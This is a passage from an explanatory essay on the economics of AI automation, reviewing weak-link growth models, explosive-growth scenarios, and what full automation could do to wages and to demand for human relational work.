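| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer at an elasticity of 0.5. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the share of income earned by all cognitive work at roughly one third, assuming that it is half of labour's two-thirds share. In a similar example that Jones published later, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces half of all inputs and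 GDP rises by 19 per cent. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2, whereas output would double at 0.5.

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises tenfold when the tasks that make up the first 90 per cent of costs become free, and tenfold again when that share reaches 99 per cent. Two economists who expect AI to do "nearly everything" could therefore differ by a factor of ten in their forecasts of output, if one means 90 per cent and the other means 99.

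These are one-off gains, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take. A 50 per cent gain over a decade adds about four percentage points a year and then stops. A tenfold gain over twenty years would mean 12 per cent growth a year. Weak links keep growth slow only if AI takes over the remaining tasks slowly, or never takes over a large part of them.

The table also leaves out the other work that people displaced by AI could do. Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of costs, and that people who lose cognitive jobs can do the other work equally well. If they all moved into it, the labour available for that work would double. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise by 100% instead of 50%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would probably start near 50% and move towards 100%.

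In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy that he expected AI to affect in that time by the likely cost savings, and the result was low because he assumed that AI would affect few tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs that year and got 0.7 points. Both estimates cover a limited set of uses over one decade, so they don't address what would happen if AI could do most work.

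The elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of those studies put the average at 0.3, but more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Evidence from computers also suggests an elasticity below one. Their share of private-business income peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously, because prices fell faster than use grew. But much of that growth was more computing for tasks that computers already did, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast AI could make s larger by taking over new tasks.

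### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much American growth has depended on automation. The March 2026 version of their paper covers private business from 1950 to 2023. Over those years, total factor productivity, the part of output that does not come from having more workers and equipment, grew by 1.2 per cent a year.

In Jones and Tonetti's task model, a machine takes over a task when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year at least. Only the tasks that machines do benefit, and their weight in the economy is capital's share of income, which averaged 35 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.3 points of growth a year. Everything else, including people getting better at their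 tasks, contributes about −0.1 points. This is fairly plausible, since a graduate today is probably not much better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Had they stayed at a third, those tasks would have become so cheap that almost no spending went to them, and better machines would have made almost no difference to total output. Productivity growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 per cent.

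The figure depends heavily on how fast automation proceeded, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which of them machines did in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". For private business, it implies that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result almost disappears. The loss is also 57 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1 but 134 per cent at 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen. The exact percentage therefore deserves little trust, but the idea behind it is easier to accept because it explains how computers could improve so much while the economy kept growing at 2 per cent.

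### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas make machines better at every task. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output again, although weak links slow this loop.

In a simulation where machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2.0 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. For 75 years, it makes little difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything, but if people keep 3 per cent of the tasks, it eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

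In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Like the formula for software progress, the model must fail before then. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate. It therefore describes an economy that has already changed, and is not evidence of whether or when that change will happen.

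Jones and Tonetti label their work preliminary, and their results have changed as they revised it. Their slides from January 2026 used an elasticity of 0.5 and included only the slower kind of simulation, in which income was 19 per cent above trend by 2060 and became infinite after about 178 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, describes this as explosive growth with a 75-year delay, which might give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. Jones also warns that harm could come sooner than growth, since breaking one link can break the chain. The March version lowered the elasticity to 0.3 and added the computer-industry case. In Jones's slides from May, growth in that case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

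The slower simulation's results for the next few decades changed little between the paper's January and March versions, but in the long run growth no longer explodes. In the model, growth explodes when the combined strength of the feedback is above one. For the slower case, this figure was 1.40 in the January version and 0.95 in the March version. Predictions for the next century based on the paper therefore depend on a number that crossed the threshold within three months.

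### Would the last tasks take decades?

In the simulations, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. As long as the split of income between capital and labour stays roughly stable, each extra percentage point in the rate of automation adds about 1.4 points to growth at an elasticity of 0.3. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year, the remaining human tasks halve about every 40 years. If machines instead took over 20 per cent of them each year, the remaining tasks would halve about every three years, and growth would be close to 30 per cent even with weak links.

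Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post responding to a later version with an elasticity of 0.2, makes roughly this forecast. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. He or she argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The evidence for the robots is indirect, though. AI has improved quickly on cognitive tests, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern, with only ordinary engineering left to do on the hardware.

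Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples are helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a famous 2005 race between them.

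Not all of these tasks need hold back growth. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He thinks energy, food, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks, but that an economy could grow without expanding arts and crafts, hospitality or even judicial work. Jones and Tonetti instead assume in their formula that every task is a bottleneck. Under that formula, if professional footballers stayed human for ever, football would eventually hold back the whole economy, but in a real economy people would just have fewer matches than they wanted relative to everything else. Rewiring buildings is much more likely to be a real bottleneck, and automating it would require a robot.

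Another criticism is that a model fitted to past automation excludes by assumption the case that AI researchers care about. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks. In the model, companies therefore cannot aim research at the tasks that hold them back, and AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. Coey also suggests treating AI as a digital workforce that firms can enlarge through investment, which would ease the shortage of slowly improving human labour. He concedes that these changes are far easier to suggest than to build into a model.

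Coey was responding to the January results, and the computer-industry case partly answers his objection because it lets machines improve much faster everywhere. But it still assumes a single stock of ideas, and it bases the rate of improvement on one industry's record between 1987 and 2017. On the other hand, firms have always had good reason to aim research at their most expensive tasks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects that effort. It cannot reflect the effect of machines that do the research themselves. Whether such machines would change the rate depends on how strong the feedback in AI research is, and on whether skill at AI research carries over to work such as plumbing and nursing.

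### Does output pay for more compute?

Growth need not explode even with no weak links left. Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI shows this most clearly in its extension to science. Once machines do all bottleneck work, total output is nearly proportional to the stock of compute times the level of technology. Without technical progress, output grows at the same rate as compute, g_Q.

If AI also does the science, technology improves faster when there is more compute for research, and more slowly as ideas become harder to find. The number β measures that second effect, as it did for AI software. Technology can keep growing steadily only if compute grows β times as fast as technology does, so technology grows at g_Q/β. Output benefits from both compute and technology and grows at

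g_Q(1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and β is 3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for ideas in the whole economy, output grows by about 13 per cent a year. If β is 0.5, output grows by 30 per cent. These rates are very high, and they can last even while the population shrinks, which the usual models of research do not allow. But they stay constant, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and a richer economy does not build more of it.

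The result changes if some output is spent on compute. Suppose the economy spends 20 per cent of its output on new compute, and each unit of compute produces half its cost in output every year. If nothing wears out, compute grows by 10 per cent a year. If better technology then doubles what each unit produces, compute grows by 20 per cent a year. More compute speeds up research, which raises growth again. In this simple version, growth explodes no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as research keeps producing them. The economic loop in the model by Davidson and colleagues works in a similar way, and *GATE* also links investment in AI to output.

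Over a few years, Restrepo's assumption is probably closer to the truth, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and doubling the budget does not halve the time. Over several decades, an economy that became many times richer would very likely build more compute. His result would then apply only if something that money cannot easily buy, such as energy or land, limited how fast compute could grow.

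### Slow adoption and physical limits

AI's ability to do a task raises output only when someone uses it for that task. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that people and institutions limit the speed of adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity.

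History gives some support to their view. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a power source in the American economy until 1920. Electric light and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. The steam engine raised annual productivity growth by only 0.2 percentage points for twenty years, and by 0.38 points for the next twenty.

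AI reaches users over networks and devices they already have, which should shorten the delay in adoption, although firms still have to change how they work. Slow adoption also does less to keep growth normal than people who cite it often suppose, because it delays the gains from AI taking over weak-link tasks but does not make them smaller. The speed of adoption matters a great deal, but less than the share of tasks that AI can eventually do. If AI eventually raised output tenfold, spreading the gain over forty years would still mean growth of about 6 per cent a year from AI alone, three times the historical rate. If AI raised output only by half, the same delay would leave about 1 per cent a year.

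Land, minerals and energy also set physical limits on growth. AI cannot create more land, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a bottleneck once human labour no longer is. Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive" growth as about ten times faster than today's in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argue that people who appeal to physical limits rarely calculate how much growth could happen before those limits are reached.

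The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of how far output could rise. Suppose that land and natural resources account for 5 per cent of costs, that their supply is fixed, and that everything else becomes unlimited. At an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise twentyfold, which would take about 16 years at 20 per cent annual growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, it could rise only about 3.6-fold, which would take seven years at the same rate. Compute has more room to grow. Restrepo cites estimates that the world can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second and might one day perform 10⁵⁴, so compute could double every year for more than a century before reaching that limit. The need for electricity and permits to build data centres is likely to slow its growth much sooner.

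Governments could also choose to slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt this would work for long, because it would probably need lasting cooperation among all major countries while the incentive to build AI stayed strong and training costs kept falling.

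## What would happen to wages if machines could do all work?

Faster growth would not guarantee higher wages. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that in almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower the labour share. Economists disagree about which effect would be larger, and so about whether wages would rise, stall or collapse.

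### Compute plus labour

Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI assumes that some finite amount of compute can do each kind of work that people do, although the amount may be enormous for some kinds. It also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Suppose machines could do all work, but only people grow food while machines do everything else. The number of farmers stays roughly constant, so the food supply does too, while the supply of everything else keeps multiplying. Food becomes more valuable relative to other goods, until a tonne is worth more than the compute that could produce it. Firms then move some compute into farming. The same eventually happens to all bottleneck work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. People can still do bottleneck work alongside the machines, and firms may leave some supplementary work, such as literature or hospitality,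 entirely to people.

Once machines do all bottleneck work, compute and labour add to output separately instead of making each other more valuable. For example, an economy might have 100 workers and two tasks, design and care. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of design and care. A machine needs 10 units of compute to do as much design as one worker, and 40 units to do as much care.

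If machines can do only design, they do all of it and people do all the care. With 16,000 units of compute, the economy gets 1,600 units of design and 100 of care, so output is 400. Labour gets half of that, so the wage is 2.

If machines can do care as well, each worker who does care saves 40 units of compute. The 100 workers therefore count as 4,000 units, which brings the economy's total to the equivalent of 20,000. Output is highest when half of this goes to each task, which gives 1,000 units of design, 250 of care and an output of 500. Each unit of compute now produces 0.025 units of output, and a worker produces 40 times as much, so the wage is 1.

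| What machines can do | Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | 16,000 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| Design and care | 16,000 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| Design only | 96,000 | 980 | 4.9 | 50% |
| Design and care | 96,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 4% |

More compute makes people's labour more valuable as long as only people can do care work. Once machines can do it too, the wage stays at 1 however much compute the economy has.

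In general, when all work is bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model approaches

A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. A worker earns A times the amount of compute needed to replace them. No employer would pay more, because renting the compute would be cheaper. The wage does not fall to zero, because that compute has other valuable uses. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise firms would automate their work too.

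### How small could labour's share become?

The formula also caps the labour share at H/(Q + H). Restrepo estimates H from the computing power of the human brain. If four billion workers each have a brain that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, H is 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second. The labour share is then at most one half when the world's computers match that total, and at most 1 per cent when they have 99 times as much computing power.

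The brain estimate is very uncertain, and the figures Restrepo cites range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. But compute has been growing so fast that this uncertainty changes the dates less than one might expect. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about 10²² operations a second in total, and the stock has doubled roughly every ten months. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if the doubling continued.

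| Operations a second per brain | Years until the labour share is at most half | Years until it is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 7 | 13 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | 16 |
| 10¹⁷ | 13 | 18 |
| 10¹⁸ | 16 | 21 |

These are not forecasts. Sixteen years of such growth would multiply the stock of chips by several hundred thousand, and a shortage of electricity could stop it much sooner. The limit also applies only once machines do all bottleneck work, however many chips exist. A brain's processing speed may be a poor guide to how much compute an AI needs for the same job. Inefficient software might need a thousand times more, while a specialised system might need far less, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

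### Why comparative advantage does not raise the cap

Restrepo's result is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, although it seems to contradict it, as the earlier example of the radiologist shows. In an hour, the computer could read 1,000 scans or give ten consultations, while the radiologist could read ten scans or give five consultations. If there is only one computer and one radiologist, the radiologist gives all the consultations and may earn a lot for them.

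A million computers can read far more scans than one radiologist could discuss with patients, so some of the computers have to give consultations too. A computer gives ten consultations an hour and the radiologist gives five, so an hour of the radiologist's work is worth half an hour of computer time. The radiologist still has a comparative advantage in consultations and does nothing else, but earns only 10 cents an hour if computer time costs 20 cents an hour.

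In David Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but both need not. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices at which the small country trades. An economy with AGI is like a very large, growing country, and the human workforce is like a small country of constant size that trades with it.

The small country still does better by trading than it would by living alone. Restrepo's most reassuring result depends on the same idea.

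### Could people opt out and keep their old wages?

Suppose that 1 per cent of all workers, with the same mix of skills as the rest, moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before. If production has constant returns to scale, so that halving all inputs halves output, they would produce 1 per cent of the old output and earn their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers had been producing, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If their old wages were higher than their current ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot raise output. Total wages with AGI must therefore be at least as high as without it.

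This guarantee covers only total wages, so some occupations can still lose a great deal. It is also relative to an economy with no compute at all. In the two-task economy, 100 people working without machines would produce 50 and earn 0.5 each. Their wage of 1 with AGI is twice that, but only half of what they earned just before machines could do care work. Restrepo shows that wages always fall in this way when machines take over an occupation's last task as soon as they can do it, though the change is gradual if compute is scarce.

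The proof fails altogether if the economy also needs something that nobody can make more of. People in the zone would have to outbid data centres and robot factories for land and energy, and might not be able to.

Suppose output equals land^0.3 × (effective labour)^0.7, where effective labour includes both people and the machines that can replace them. If effective labour rises a hundredfold on the same land, output and land rents rise about 25-fold, but the wage falls by about 75 per cent because each worker has much less land to work with. Productivity would have to rise about fourfold to restore the old wage.

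Restrepo acknowledges this exception but thinks it is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. In the example, if people originally earned 70 from work and 30 from land, they would then earn about 18 from work and 750 from land. People as a group would be better off, but workers who own no land would be worse off.

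The example also exaggerates land's importance today. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5 per cent and see no marked rise. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same hundredfold increase would cut the wage by only about 21 per cent, which a 26 per cent rise in productivity would offset. But if land is a poor substitute for other inputs, its share of income would grow as machines multiplied, and wages would fall further than this formula implies. Trammell and Korinek think any hard limit from natural resources is far off, since human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

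### When would wages rise, stall or fall?

Machines in Restrepo's model can replace people perfectly within each kind of work, given enough compute. Trammell and Korinek also cover models in which machines can produce everything but differ slightly from people. They compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once firms have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from working together and total wages for the existing population rise.

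The table gives Trammell's summary of what happens to wages when machines multiply and nothing else makes workers more productive.

| | People and machines are interchangeable | Machines replace people imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Land and energy are plentiful | Wages stall | Wages rise |
| Land and energy are scarce | Wages fall | Wages rise or fall |
| Larger economies are more productive | Wages rise | Wages rise |

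This contradicts the common intuition that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell replies that if a robot could do a day's valuable work on a kilowatt-hour, power companies would charge far more for it. The robot would be cheap to run only if something else, such as a shortage of land, had made its work less valuable.

Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which land is scarce and machines are imperfect substitutes for people. If technical progress improves only the machines and the resource share stays constant, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below one divided by that share. This threshold is 20 when the share is 5 per cent and about 3.3 when it is 30 per cent.

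Current estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital provide little evidence about AGI, because they describe machines that cannot do most human work, while AGI by definition can do all of it. The elasticity today is no higher than one, which makes both thresholds look remote. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* makes a similar argument when it dismisses falling wages as empirically implausible.

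Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if investors put their money into robots instead of the tools people use. Suppose that robots produce some goods alone, while people produce others with equipment that earns a third of the income from those goods. If robots become four times as productive, investors buy robots instead of equipment until equipment is scarce enough to yield the same return. Equipment per worker then falls to an eighth and the wage halves. People would have to become twice as productive with the remaining equipment to earn what they did before. Trammell thinks this shift could make him more pessimistic about wages than people who worry mainly about land.

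Averages also hide large differences between workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which firms need labour to build AI. As AI improves, workers whom it can replace earn less, even though total output grows. Pay rises in line with output for doctors, teachers and others whom AI cannot replace, and faster still for the engineers who build it. The pay gap between these engineers and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group, so retraining some replaceable workers as engineers would not narrow it.

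The engineers' gains depend on AI companies continuing to need them. If AI did most AI research, as it would under strong recursive self-improvement, the engineers would become replaceable too.

### Could wages collapse before machines can do everything?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines move steadily up the ranking. New occupations do not protect workers in their model, because a new job only recombines basic abilities that people already had. For example, writing instructions for a chatbot involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, and reading and judging the result.

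As automation advances, firms spread their machines over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. Once that is no longer true, some workers have to go back to tasks that machines can also do, and they earn no more than it costs to use a machine instead. If the economy has K times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do a fraction K/(1 + K) of all tasks. The threshold is 50 per cent when K is one, 91 per cent when it is ten and 99 per cent when it is 100.

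In one of their examples, K is ten and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. The wage rises nearly sevenfold as machines take over the first 83 per cent of tasks, then falls back to its starting level by the time they can do 91 per cent. Only people can do the remaining 9 per cent, but so many workers are available for those tasks that pay falls anyway. The earlier rise in wages would have given observers no reason to expect this fall.

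More investment raises the capital stock, K, which delays the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Burst of automation | AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |
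| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |

The dates are assumptions based on a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The burst scenario may be the most useful for judging the effects of a rapid acceleration in AI, because it does not require AGI. AI that took over most office work within a few years could push wages down until firms had built enough factories, vehicles and equipment to make labour scarce again. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek adds that wages may fall even in the business-as-usual scenario if automation happens too quickly.

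Faster research can also help workers. When Korinek and Suh add automated innovation to the model, productivity rises, and so do the returns to both labour and capital. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make wages fall sooner but settle at a higher level.

The level at which wages settle is the least reliable part of the simulations. In the model, a worker is worth one unit of capital once machines can do everything, and current data cannot show whether that is right. If a worker were worth ten units, the wage would settle ten times higher. Trammell calls the calculation misguided for this reason and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for it. In their joint survey, they still conclude that wages would rise at first, but say that whether wages later fall depends on exactly how full automation comes about.

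### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive. In January 2025 he put the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

Barnett argues that, in the short term, AI workers could multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be extremely hard. Labour would become abundant relative to equipment, so the value of an extra worker would fall. But he thinks faster innovation could outweigh this for many years, because AI would also improve technology and help build the equipment.

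He argues that in the long term, innovation must run out. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Without further innovation, more workers on the same land would earn less, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages could not stay below subsistence, because people starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers would remove this floor, since they need electricity instead of food and could eventually do the same work with less energy than a person.

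The long-term argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but it supports the 100-year forecast only weakly. A limit that might apply after thousands of years of innovation does not show that wages will fall this century. For that to happen, land would also have to matter much more than it does now. If natural resources keep a 5 per cent share of income and productivity stays the same, effective labour would have to rise about a trillionfold to cut the wage by 75 per cent. Barnett's better argument for a wage crash within 20 years is that equipment would be scarce, but the shortage would last only until AI and robots had built more.

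In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett says he and Trammell give almost the same conditions for falling wages. They disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are.

Rising energy prices could hurt workers sooner than rising land prices. *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, a May 2026 editorial in the Hindustan Times, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres will use 8.5 per cent of America's peak power in 2027, up from 4.1 per cent in 2025. If AI companies bid up the price of energy and land, the same dollar wage would buy less. The editorial warns that people could eventually become uneconomical, as horses did after cars arrived.

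Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living, as the history of horses shows. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but owners kept fewer of them once their work was worth less than their feed and stabling. Yet Trammell and Korinek point out that total real spending on horses and on sailing boats has risen and fallen with technology and taste without approaching zero. Buyers may likewise keep paying for human work because a human does it, but this need not support as many workers as before.

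Unlike horses, people can also own the machines that replace them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence but expect it to make most people much better off, because they would have income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their conclusion depends on who owns the machines. For someone without savings or government support, a wage below subsistence would in practice mean unemployment, since nobody could live on it.

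### Correct wages, unimportant workers

In all these models workers still earn their marginal product, so the theory of wages holds even where wages collapse, but labour matters less to the rest of the economy. Restrepo's title refers to his point that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI they "would not be missed".

In the two-task economy with 96,000 units of compute, output would fall by 29 per cent if half the workers stopped working while only people could do care. If machines could also do care, output would fall by 2 per cent. The theory would still give the correct wage in that case, but wages would make up only 4 per cent of total income.

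## What work would people still be paid to do?

Restrepo's cap on wages assumes that enough compute can replace a worker in any job, so it does not apply where buyers specifically want a person. To a listener who cares who is playing, a robot's concert is a different product from a violinist's, however well the robot plays. If enough spending went to such work, people could keep a large share of income even after machines could do everything else more cheaply.

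The fullest case that this will happen is *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind.

### Why spending might move towards people

Relational work is work that buyers value partly because a human does it. Imas includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. Many of these jobs would survive only in part. Machines could take over a doctor's insurance forms and even the diagnosis, but the job would remain if patients paid extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them.

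Imas argues that as machines make other goods cheap, people can afford more, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on things that involve other people. Similarly, when machines transformed farming, the share of American workers who farmed fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now, because people spent their growing incomes on other things. He cites research by Diego Comin and others, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

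Imas also expects demand for relational work to be hard to satisfy, because people partly want to have what others lack. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a randomly chosen group could not get it.

He accepts that the labour share may fall, but thinks it will remain substantial in rich countries. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

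Today's service jobs are limited evidence that people would still pay for human workers if machines could do the same work. Imas notes that relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans, but people now pay nurses largely because no machine can nurse. The employment figures would be the same even if patients did not care who looked after them. His Starbucks example does not isolate a preference for human workers either. The company tried to automate more of its work, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. But its chief executive credited ceramic cups and good seats, which do not need a barista, as well as handwritten notes.

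### When would the human share last?

Suppose that total income is 100 units, that people spend 30 of them on relational work, and that income then rises tenfold to 1,000. Relational work keeps its share only if spending on it rises to 300. Since the number of workers stays about the same, their pay would have to rise tenfold. If spending on them only doubled, they would earn twice as much as before, but their share of income would fall from 30 to 6 per cent.

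So spending on relational work has to rise at least in proportion to income, and whether it does depends on how quickly people get enough of everything else. Trammell illustrates this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one. But prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit of a good or service adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services.

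The table keeps L at one and increases K. In the middle column, people get more of the same machine-made goods. In the last column, inventors add new kinds of goods, each as satisfying as the first, as fast as production grows, so nobody has more than one unit of any kind.

| Machine-made goods per person | Human share of spending, same goods | Human share of spending, new kinds of goods |
|---|---|---|
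| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

If the economy produces more and more of the same goods, people eventually have so many that the price falls faster than the quantity grows, and nearly all spending goes to human services. If it produces new kinds of goods instead, their price stays up and spending on them grows with the quantity. People enjoy human services equally in both cases.

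### Would people prefer something new?

Trammell expects a future more like the last column. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together now make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6 per cent.

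In an exchange below his essay, Imas replies that performers are the wrong group to look at because care and education are far larger. He adds that rich people today, unlike medieval lords, already choose from a huge range of machine-made goods, yet they still spend heavily on human services. Trammell answers that they do so only because nobody has yet invented goods they would prefer. He concedes that the relational share may have risen over time if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational.

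Trammell is right that billionaires' spending is weak evidence about goods that do not exist yet. It is harder to judge how far his history of singers applies to nurses, because no machine has yet competed with nurses across their whole job.

New products also compete for people's time. Trammell gives an example in which an hour with a human service always yields one unit of satisfaction, while an hour with machine-made entertainment yields more as the machines improve. Once the entertainment yields more than one unit an hour, people stop using the human service even if it is free. He compares them to riders who, given driverless taxis, would not take one with a driver at any price. The argument is convincing for entertainment and taxis, but less so for a patient who wants company through the night.

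### Would the owners spend their money on people?

Paid relational work depends on people spending money instead of reinvesting it in machines that other machines build. If people invest 80 per cent of all income this way and spend half of the rest on services performed by people, those services receive only 10 per cent of income. Trammell thinks the share invested could keep rising, because people who never tire of accumulating capital save more than others and come to own most of it over time. They may compete for status by owning companies instead of hiring staff.

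In a conversation with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas replies that wealthy people will consume more once the return on new capital falls. But, as the three discuss, low returns would also mean slower growth than they expect from transformative AI. A large human share is therefore hard to combine with explosive growth, at least while that growth lasts.

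Patel raises the related objection that the human part of the economy may shrink relative to the rest, because machines that build factories and do research for each other don't buy human services, such as coffee made by a barista. Yet as long as people own the machines, the income eventually reaches someone who could spend it on those services. The objection is strongest if AI systems control their own earnings, or if the fastest-growing firms are those that reinvest everything.

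Tastes could change too. People may come to regard an AI therapist as better and stop missing the human one. In the same conversation, Imas suggests that natural selection might work against this, since people who dislike handing their social lives to machines may be more likely to find partners and have children. But habits can change within a few years, much faster than selection, which takes generations.

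### What do people pay for human-made work?

People say they prefer human work. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same paintings less, and thought them worth less, when they were labelled as made by AI.

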